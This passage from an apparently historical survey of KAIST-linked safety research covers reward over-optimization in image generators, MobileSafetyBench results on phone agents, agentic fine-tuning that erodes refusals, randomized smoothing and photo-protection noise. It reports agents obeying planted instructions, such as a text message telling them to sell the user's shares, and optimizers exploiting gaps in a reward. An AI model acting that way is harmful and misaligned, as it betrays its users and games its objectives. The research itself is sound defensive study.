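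A much simpler method did almost as well. Lee and colleagues had the original generator make 16 images per prompt and kept the four with the highest rewards. In 46% of comparisons, at least seven raters preferred these to randomly chosen images for matching the prompt, with no loss of quality. But every request then takes several times as much computing.

The paper left reinforcement learning to future work. *DPOK* (2023), by Ying Fan, Lee and eight others, used it, with a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. Two of its authors had funding from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre at Berkeley. Recent work such as *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) still cites the first Google paper, alongside newer reinforcement learning methods.

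### Confidence in the reward model

Such methods may over-optimize the reward. Kyuyoung Kim, Jongheon Jeong and colleagues studied this problem in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024), using a tool from the reliability work. Kim was at KAIST, where Jeong also did his part before moving to Korea University. Shin and Lee were the last two authors.

They first measured how well existing reward models agree with people. They generated 27,500 images from 550 prompts and asked three people whether each image matched its prompt. At least two of the three said yes for 42% of the images. They then computed each reward model's AUROC for detecting the matching images.

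| Reward model | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.1% | 59.5% | 71.7% |
| BLIP-2 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 61.3% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% | 65.7% | 77.4% |
| PickScore | 74.7% | 73.1% | 78.5% |
| TextNorm (new method) | 78.8% | 80.7% | 84.4% |

CLIP and BLIP-2 were trained on images and captions, while ImageReward and PickScore were also trained on human preferences. BLIP-2 did little better than chance on counting. To test the effect of optimizing for such a reward, the researchers generated 16, 64 or 256 images and kept the one with the highest reward. With BLIP-2, the chosen images got worse as the pool grew, although a larger pool should give a better image.

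TextNorm asks how strongly the reward model favours the actual prompt over similar but wrong ones. If x₀ is the prompt, y the image and x₁ to xₘ the wrong prompts, the new reward is

exp(r(x₀,y)/τ) / [exp(r(x₀,y)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(r(xⱼ,y)/τ)]

where τ controls how sharply differences count. Take τ = 1, the prompt "two dogs" and one wrong prompt, "three dogs". Suppose the first image has a reward of 2 for both prompts. The reward model cannot tell which prompt fits, so the new reward is 50%. A second image with rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 gets 73%. The raw reward would have ranked the first image higher, but TextNorm prefers the second.

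This formula is a softmax over prompts instead of categories, and Kim and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline for the idea that a softmax can measure confidence. It is the clearest case of people from Shin's laboratory bringing an idea from reliability research into alignment. The formula also has a second source, the Google reward model, whose extra training task used the same softmax over altered prompts.

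The choice of wrong prompts matters a great deal. PickScore's AUROC over all the prompts was 76.4%. Random wrong prompts lowered it to 64.1%, while similar prompts written by a language model raised it to 78.0%. Lee's confidence loss had likewise benefited most from unfamiliar images close to the familiar ones. Combining PickScore with ImageReward raised the AUROC to 82.2%, so most of the gain came from using two reward models rather than from the confidence measure.

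In human comparisons, generators tuned on the images TextNorm scored highest were preferred for matching the prompt about twice as often as those tuned with the older rewards. The advantage was larger with reinforcement learning, but image quality fell. The researchers suspect that quality fell because their labellers had judged mainly whether the image matched the prompt. If so, a stronger optimizer was still exploiting what the reward left out. The researchers had also set some of TextNorm's parameters on the benchmark they used to test it, a weakness it shares with the early detectors.

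### Labels from the model itself

The same pair of senior authors returned to the cost of labels in Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, this time for language models. Dongyoung Kim was the first author and Jaehyung Kim, the alumnus now at Yonsei, the last. They began with 2,000 labelled pairs of answers, 3.3% of a public dataset, and trained a model on them with direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model. The trained model itself implies a reward:

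r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

Here π is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y for prompt x, π₀ is the probability before training, and β scales the reward. An answer has a high reward if training made it more probable. For example, suppose β = 1 and training tripled one answer's probability but left another's unchanged. Their rewards are log 3 and 0, and the formula from PEBBLE gives the first a 75% chance of being preferred.

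The model then writes two answers to each new prompt, labels them with this formula and trains on the result, in three rounds with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts. Some of its labels will be wrong. SURF threw out low-confidence labels, whereas Kim and colleagues soften them so that the model learns less from each.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with reference answers, the win rate, corrected for length, rose from 7.6% to 15.4%. The method also did better than training on all the labels in the dataset. It still used nearly all of the dataset's prompts, so it saves labelling rather than prompts. Both this paper and the one on image generators had first authors at KAIST and list both professors as authors, but neither states who supervised the students.

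### Agents that control a phone

Back at KAIST, Lee's group began to study LLM agents. A chatbot's mistakes are limited to bad text, but an agent with access to a phone can wrongly send a message or sell shares. *MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on a simulated Android phone with 13 apps. Many tasks come in pairs with the same instruction but different levels of risk. For example, "Share this photo" is harmless if the photo shows a landscape, but if it shows a credit card, the agent should refuse or ask the user first. Comparing results on both versions shows whether an agent is cautious or simply bad at using a phone.

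In October 2024, Lee described the benchmark as having 100 tasks, half of them for safety. The project's website, *MobileSafetyBench*, lists 80. The version for the AAAI conference in 2026 has 250, of which 100 are low-risk, 100 are high-risk and 50 contain a planted instruction, such as a text message telling the agent to sell the user's shares.

In that version GPT-4o completed 82% of the low-risk tasks, but it also completed 60% of the high-risk ones and refused only 31%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 73% of the low-risk tasks and refused 64% of the high-risk ones. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, refused 67% of the high-risk tasks but did not distinguish them well from the low-risk ones, 73% of which it also refused. GPT-5, the newest of the ten models in the main comparison, had the best balance between completing low-risk tasks and refusing high-risk ones. None of the ten refused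 more than 70% of the high-risk tasks. Planted instructions were harder still to resist. Claude resisted 15 of 50, Gemini 1.5 Pro eight and GPT-4o three.

Lee and colleagues also showed the models the risky content on its own and asked about it directly. GPT-4o recognized the risk in 92% of cases, but as an agent it handled only 36% of them safely. For Claude the figures were 92% and 66%, while Gemini did about equally well in both settings. A safety test based on questions would therefore have greatly overstated how safely two of the three models act as agents. Telling GPT-4o to write down possible dangers before acting raised its refusals of high-risk tasks from 6% to 36% and barely affected harmless tasks.

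Lee (2024) presented the project in a short talk, also called *MobileSafetyBench*, which the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published. He took Apple's planned assistant as his example and asked how to ensure the safety of software with direct access to personal information. He concluded that putting an LLM agent on a phone without further precautions may be unwise. He called it surprising that OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, was safer than the others and about as helpful, though much slower. The talk covered everyday harms such as leaked security codes, not larger risks from AI.

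He also co-wrote a 2025 KAIST study on how people could misuse agents connected to the web, for example to spread misinformation.

### Making agents consider consequences

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), including Sungsoo Ahn, another of Shin's former students, tried to improve on simple safety instructions. Before acting, the agent draws up a causal influence diagram, a chart of facts it does not control, choices it can make, and goals, with arrows showing what affects what. If someone asks the agent to run a program, the diagram might link "the code leaks user data" and "run or reject" to the goal "safety". The agent receives the diagram as text at every step and can revise it as it learns more.

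On the 80-task version of the phone benchmark, this raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on high-risk tasks by 54 percentage points compared with the earlier safety instructions. On a set of 4,050 tests with dangerous code, its refusal rate rose from 31% to 47%, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 54% to 42%. The improvement was smaller on a third benchmark, where the requests are openly harmful.

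Success on harmless phone tasks fell by up to 14%, mainly because agents asked for permission before reading text messages. Some users might want to be asked, but an assistant that asks every time is less useful. Two out of five attacks still succeeded, which is far too often for an agent that runs code.

### Harmless training that weakens safety

Companies often turn a general language model into an agent by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the job. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) asked whether this makes a model less safe even when none of the examples is harmful. They fine-tuned three open models on web browsing. They also fine-tuned the same three models, along with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on writing code. The table shows the web browsing results before and after fine-tuning.

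| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after training, but some of the increase may come from new skill rather than lost caution, since a model that can barely use a browser will fail at harmful tasks too. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often than before. Only Llama clearly became more willing, and the paper gives two sets of figures for it. In a second table, the trained Llama agent completed 76.2% of the harmful tasks and refused none.

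The evidence from coding is stronger, because refusals fell in all five models. Gemini's refusals dropped from 19.9% to 3.2%, while its completed attacks rose from 50.2% to 77.8%. GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell only from 40.1% to 37.0%.

The remedy, PING, changes how the agent's responses begin. Before fine-tuning, every refusal by Llama on the web tasks started with "I cannot". When the researchers forced the trained agent to start each response with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless ones fell by more than half. PING searches for a better opening. In each of 20 rounds, a language model proposes five openings, and a program scores each by how many harmful tasks the agent refuses and how many harmless ones it completes. The best opening raised the refusal rate on harmful tasks by an average of 68 percentage points on the web and 45 in coding, and lowered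 success on harmless tasks by 1.8 points.

Hahm and colleagues also found a direction in the trained agents' activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. It still responded to phrases such as "hacking tools" even when the agent went on to obey, so these agents, like the phone agents, detected harm without acting on it. Adding the direction to the activations raised Llama's refusals on the web tasks from 0% to 96%.

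PING's protection is uneven. With it, the Llama coding agent refused only 36% of dangerous requests, or 39% with an added filter model. The search used a few tasks from the same benchmarks as the final test, so PING's effect on other kinds of harm is less certain. Dongyoon Hahm, first author of this paper and the one on causal diagrams, was an undergraduate at KAIST advised by Lee.

Two later papers by other researchers tested other possible remedies. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) examined agents trained on synthetic data that included harmful actions. Removing those actions did not remove the misalignment, so inspecting training examples one by one may not be enough. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reported more encouraging results for models fine-tuned to write insecure code. The skill appeared before the broader misbehaviour, and stopping training early preserved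 the skill without the misbehaviour. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. However, writing insecure code is itself harmful, and early stopping may work differently for agents that learn only harmless tasks.

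## Robustness and language model research by later graduates, 2020 to 2026

Kimin Lee's group tests its defences by experiment, while Jongheon Jeong's doctoral research was on defences that come with a proof. His thesis, *On the Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy in Smoothed Classifiers*, won the dissertation award of KAIST's College of Engineering in 2024, according to the Trustworthy AI Lab, which he now leads at Korea University.

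### How noise gives a guarantee

Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies of an image, came from outside KAIST. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out how large a change the resulting "smoothed" classifier can withstand. If the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes, no change to the image shorter than

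R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The length of a change is the Euclidean distance over all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions largely overlap. At worst, a change of length r lowers the winning class's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius R is 0.64. A change of length 0.32 can then cut the share from 90% to 74%, but the change must reach 0.64 before the share can drop to 50% and another class can win. Raising p to 0.99 increases the radius to 1.16.

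More noise also enlarges the radius if p stays the same, but p usually falls because noise hides details that the classifier needs. This is the trade-off in Jeong's title. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training with noisy images gives a smoothed classifier 76.6% accuracy at σ = 0.25 and 47.2% at σ = 1.

### Making the noisy copies agree

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, looked for a way to raise p through training. They kept the usual objective, which rewards correct answers on noisy images, and added a second term:

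E_δ[ℓ(F(x+δ), y) + λ · ℓ(F(x+δ), F̂(x))]

F(x+δ) is the class probabilities predicted for one noisy copy, y is the correct label, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for mismatched predictions. F̂(x) is the average prediction over the noisy copies. The second term penalizes differences between each copy's prediction and this average, and λ is its weight. Two noisy copies per image were enough in training.

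The vote depends only on which class the network ranks first on each copy. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 95% on three copies out of four, but 40% on the fourth, where another class gets 60%. Its average confidence in the correct class is 81%, but that class wins only 75% of the votes, which at σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.34. If a network gives the correct class 60% on every copy, it is less confident, but the correct class wins every vote. Earlier training methods replaced the votes with average probabilities, because votes change in jumps and so provide no useful gradient for training. This pushes a network towards high confidence, which the guarantee does not require. Jeong and Shin's networks learned lower but steadier confidence.

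A network could also make consistent predictions by always giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10%. The cross-entropy discourages this because it also rises when the average prediction is uncertain. Networks trained with two alternatives that measured only disagreement between predictions often drifted towards such useless predictions when λ was large.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. Each percentage is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least the stated value. SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples, and MACER maximizes an approximation of the guaranteed radius.

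| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 8.3% | 4.6 hours |
| With consistency, λ = 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 27.0% | 8.7 hours |
| SmoothAdv, best settings | 53.1% | 44.9% | 37.2% | 29.1% | 23.1 hours |
| MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 34.8% | 20.2% | 14.1 hours |

The average radius rose from 0.525 to 0.737, slightly above SmoothAdv's 0.717, and training took well under half as long as SmoothAdv. However, ordinary accuracy fell by 6.7 points. With λ = 10, it fell by only 0.9 points, and 36.4% of images were still certified at radius 1.0. The gains were smaller on ImageNet. With σ = 0.5, the share of images certified at radius 1.5 rose from 29% to 37%, matching SmoothAdv, but the average radius stayed slightly below SmoothAdv's.

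The guarantee takes a lot of computation. Jeong and Shin ran the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies to certify one image, because p has to be a reliable lower bound rather than the share in a small sample. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius at σ = 0.5 cannot exceed about 1.9.

The guarantee also covers only small changes. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each pixel value by about 2 steps out of 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73, so a guarantee of this size does not cover stickers on a stop sign. Jeong and Shin warned that practitioners could misuse the technique and gain a "false sense of security". In the same statement, they called adversarial robustness one of the most important research problems towards AI safety.

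### Jeong's laboratory

The Trustworthy AI Lab's aims under AI safety include robustness, monitoring, alignment (reward models and training on preferences) and responsibility (copyright, deepfakes, fairness and privacy). Under a second heading, on large general-purpose models, the lab asks whether scale is sufficient or even necessary for trustworthiness. Jeong writes in his biography that he hopes to find simple explanations for why neural networks behave so differently from people. He uses "AI safety" mainly for reliability and misuse, and the lab's list of topics does not include loss of control over advanced AI.

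*Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), one of the lab's first papers, applied smoothing to classifiers whose training data is unavailable. It built on denoised smoothing, an existing method that cleans each noisy copy of an input before passing it to an ordinary classifier, so the classifier needs no special training. Earlier denoisers were trained on the same kind of images as the classifier. Choi and his co-authors instead used a public image generator as the denoiser.

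The researchers needed an image generator that works directly on pixels, which ruled out Stable Diffusion, since it works on a compressed version of the image. They used only the part of the generator that enlarges small pictures, reasoning that this part tends to reconstruct what is already there, while the rest may invent new content. The enlarging model also takes a second, blurrier input and a figure for how noisy that input is. Overstating this figure by a factor of 1.8 made the cleaned images sharper and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 25.2% to 29.6%. The researchers then used the generator to make a few pictures from the class names, and tuned both the generator and the classifier on them.

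They tested the method on CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written labels. Across eight datasets, attacks of length up to 0.5 cut CLIP's average accuracy from 70.3% to 4.0%. With the new method, accuracy under attack was 53.7%, with a guaranteed minimum of 44.5%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only slightly, to 69.6%. An earlier defence trained on all of ImageNet reached 36.8% under attack, which is below the new method's guaranteed minimum.

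The guarantees were much weaker on specialist images, at 11.0% for satellite photographs, 5.8% for skin lesions and 4.3% for crop diseases. CLIP is already poor at these tasks, and a denoiser cannot fix that. The method also runs every noisy copy through a large image generator, which adds to the heavy computation that smoothing already requires. The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks co-founded, donated computing for a significant part of the experiments, and two South Korean defence agencies helped fund the work.

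### Noise that protects photographs

Adversarial noise can also protect people from having their photographs manipulated. For example, a forger can fake a celebrity's arrest by keeping the face from a real photograph and using an image generator to redraw the rest, a technique called inpainting. Adding faint noise to the photograph before publishing it can make the generator fail. However, the forger chooses which part of the photograph to keep, and inpainting removes any noise outside that part.

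Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionGuard*, a paper by June Suk Choi with Jeong, Shin and Kimin Lee among the co-authors, found a weak point in the way these models work. Image generators of this kind start from random noise and remove it step by step. Ordinary ones produce rough outlines first and details later, but inpainting models show a recognisable face after the very first step, apparently because they learned to copy the part they must keep. DiffusionGuard therefore attacks only that step:

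δ = argmax ‖ε(x_T, M, x+δ)‖², with no pixel value changed by more than η

Here x is the photograph, δ is the protective noise, and M is the mask that marks the part to keep. x_T is the random starting image, and ε is the model's estimate of the noise to remove. Making this estimate as large as possible disrupts the first step, and computing the estimate takes one pass through the model instead of many. Because the forger's mask is unknown, the program randomly shrinks the outline of M each time it adjusts δ, so that δ does not depend on one exact shape.

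The test set has 42 images, mostly celebrity portraits, with five masks and ten editing requests for each, which makes 2,100 edits. The main score measures how well the edit follows the request, so a lower score means better protection. On the masks used to compute the noise, DiffusionGuard lowered the score from 24.4 to 19.0, compared with 21.2 for PhotoGuard, the main earlier method. On new masks, which represent a forger drawing a different outline, DiffusionGuard lowered the score from 24.3 to 21.8, compared with 23.3 for PhotoGuard. DiffusionGuard therefore lost more than half of its protection on new masks, and PhotoGuard lost a larger share.

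A forger can also try to remove the noise. Later work showed that saving the picture as a JPEG is often enough to defeat this kind of protection. In *BlurGuard*, another paper from Jeong's lab, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the noise's fine grain. People don't notice the grain, but it stands out when a program separates the image into coarse and fine patterns. BlurGuard blurs the noise by a different amount in each region, so the protected picture keeps nearly the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as the original. After all the removal methods tested, it kept up to 93% of its effect, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

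The protective noise in a photograph can't be changed once the photograph is online, so a forger can wait for a better removal tool, a disadvantage ordinary defences don't have. Unlike randomized smoothing, neither method offers a provable guarantee.

### Fine-tuning without forgetting

Hahm and colleagues, in Kimin Lee's group, had found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. *Learning from the Undesirable* (Yunhun Nam, Jaehyung Kim and Jeong, 2025) addresses a wider version of the problem, in which a language model tuned on a small dataset loses other abilities and becomes sensitive to wording. Nam is Jeong's student, and Kim is at Yonsei.

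Their method damages the model on purpose. At each training step it attaches a small set of extra weights and moves them one step in the direction that makes the model worse at the task. It then compares the activations h of the intact model with the activations h′ of the damaged one, and adds their average squared difference to the usual training loss:

loss = ℓ_task + λ · mean‖h − h′‖²

The damaged version shares the model's main weights, so reducing the difference makes those weights more resistant to the damage. Nam and his co-authors cite Jeong's 2020 paper, which made a classifier's answers agree across noisy images, among earlier uses of consistency. Their own method makes activations agree across versions of the same model.

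They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 general instructions. Ordinary tuning lowered its average score on three mathematics tests from 37.9 to 37.0, while the new method raised it to 43.2. The reasoning score still fell from 66.1 to 64.9 with the new method, so it did not prevent all forgetting. Another test used five differently worded prompts for school mathematics problems, and the spread in accuracy was 92.1% smaller with the new method than with ordinary tuning.

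The result closest to safety concerns how easily someone can undo a model's refusals. The researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests and then gave them five steps of training on harmful answers. On one set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from 3% to 55% for models given ordinary refusal training, but only from 4% to 10% for models trained with the new method. Five steps is very little, and a determined attacker would continue for longer. The new method also makes each training step take three times as long, or 1.7 times in a faster version. The step size has to be chosen carefully too, because steps five times larger lowered the model's general knowledge score from 73.5 to 60.4.

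The Trustworthy AI Lab's 2026 publications include work on watermarks for AI-generated video and a preprint on using preference training to reduce hallucinations in models that describe images. Jeong also published an ICML paper with Jihoon Tack on shrinking language models for role-playing.

### Tack's work on language models

Tack was joint first author of CSI, but most of his doctoral work was on other topics. Five of the 22 papers listed on his homepage are about robustness or detection. Most of the others are about efficiency, especially meta-learning (training a model to learn new tasks quickly) and efficient ways to update large models.

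In *ReMoDetect*, his main later paper on detection, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) noticed that reward models rate chatbot text above human writing, because chatbots are trained to score highly on them. They used the score from an existing, unmodified reward model to separate stories by GPT-4 from stories by people. The AUROC was 92.8%, not far below the 96.1% of Fast-DetectGPT, the best earlier detector.

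They then trained the reward model further to prefer AI text, using the same formula for paired comparisons as PEBBLE. To keep the model from memorizing the style of one chatbot, they added a penalty for large changes in its scores on old training examples. They also had Llama 3 rewrite half of each human text and trained the model to rank these mixtures between human and AI writing. For this step they cite Kimin Lee's confidence loss, which had used borderline images in the same way.

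| Version, tested on GPT-4 text | AUROC | AI texts caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 79.0% | 16.7% |
| Further training | 90.5% | 38.9% |
| With the penalty | 95.5% | 59.3% |
| With mixed texts | 97.9% | 77.0% |

The scores are averages over news, stories and biomedical text, which is why the original model scores lower here than on stories alone. The right-hand column matters more to a teacher who wants to avoid almost all false accusations. When false accusations are kept that rare, even the final version misses nearly a quarter of GPT-4's texts.

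The average AUROC across six chatbots was 95.8%, compared with 91.9% for Fast-DetectGPT. The lowest average was 82.4%, for Gemini Pro, slightly below the commercial detector GPTZero's. When another program reworded the text, the AUROC for Claude 3 Opus fell from 98.6% to 91.1%. All of these chatbots date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may write differently.

The explanation for ReMoDetect's results is also less certain than the results themselves. ReMoDetect achieved AUROCs between 94% and 99% on text from a model that had never had preference training. Lee and his co-authors suggest that the example answers used to train that model already reflected human preferences. But the detector was trained on many ChatGPT answers, so it may instead have learned a general style of machine-written text that has little to do with reward.

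Tack was third author of *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a paper on making language models withhold knowledge, such as private facts about a person. It showed that existing methods often stop a model from answering a direct question but not an indirect one. In one example, the model should forget that the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, is a civil engineer. It no longer reveals this when the question names her, but it still does when the question describes her as "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books".

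Their system, CURE, checks the answer instead of the question. The model writes a draft, and a search program uses the question and the draft to find the most relevant entries in a list of forbidden facts. A small add-on to the model then judges whether the draft reveals any of them and, if so, rewrites it. On indirect questions, CURE cut leaks by 69.2%, compared with 11.2% for a filter on the questions and 6.7% for a method that retrains the model. Answering took 1.32 times as long. Forbidding another fact only requires adding an entry to the list, and performance held steady over 20 such requests in a row.

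About three in ten of the original leaks remained. The knowledge also stays in the model, so anyone who has a copy can switch off the add-on. CURE therefore suits a company that runs its own chatbot better than one that releases its model to the public.

Tack now works at Microsoft, where he builds reinforcement learning methods and environments that train agents to work with people on long tasks. Part of the aim is for the agents to understand what the user intends, which is closer to Kimin Lee's subject than most of Tack's doctoral work was.

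### Mo and other graduates

Sangwoo Mo's best-documented contribution to reliability is CSI, of which he was the other joint first author. He wrote his thesis on learning from uncurated images, which nobody has sorted or cleaned. Such collections contain many irrelevant pictures, so the subject is close to novelty detection, but the goal is to build a more useful model rather than to detect unfamiliar inputs. Mo now leads the MOAI Lab at POSTECH, where he looks for general assumptions to build into models that combine vision, language and robotics.

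Jaehyung Kim has moved furthest into language models. His talks in 2026 included one on giving system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, more weight in safety, and another on finding biases in language models used to grade other models. He and Jeong also published a paper together at the EMNLP conference that year. Two others took up bias and generalization in industry. Junhyun Nam published with Kim, Jaeho Lee and Shin at ICLR in 2022. Sanghyuk Chun, a lead research scientist at the Korean internet company Naver, studies shortcuts, such as when a model recognises cows by the grass around them and so fails to recognise one on a beach. He also wants models to output "I don't know" when an input is unlike anything they have learned. Kimin Lee's first detector had the same aim.
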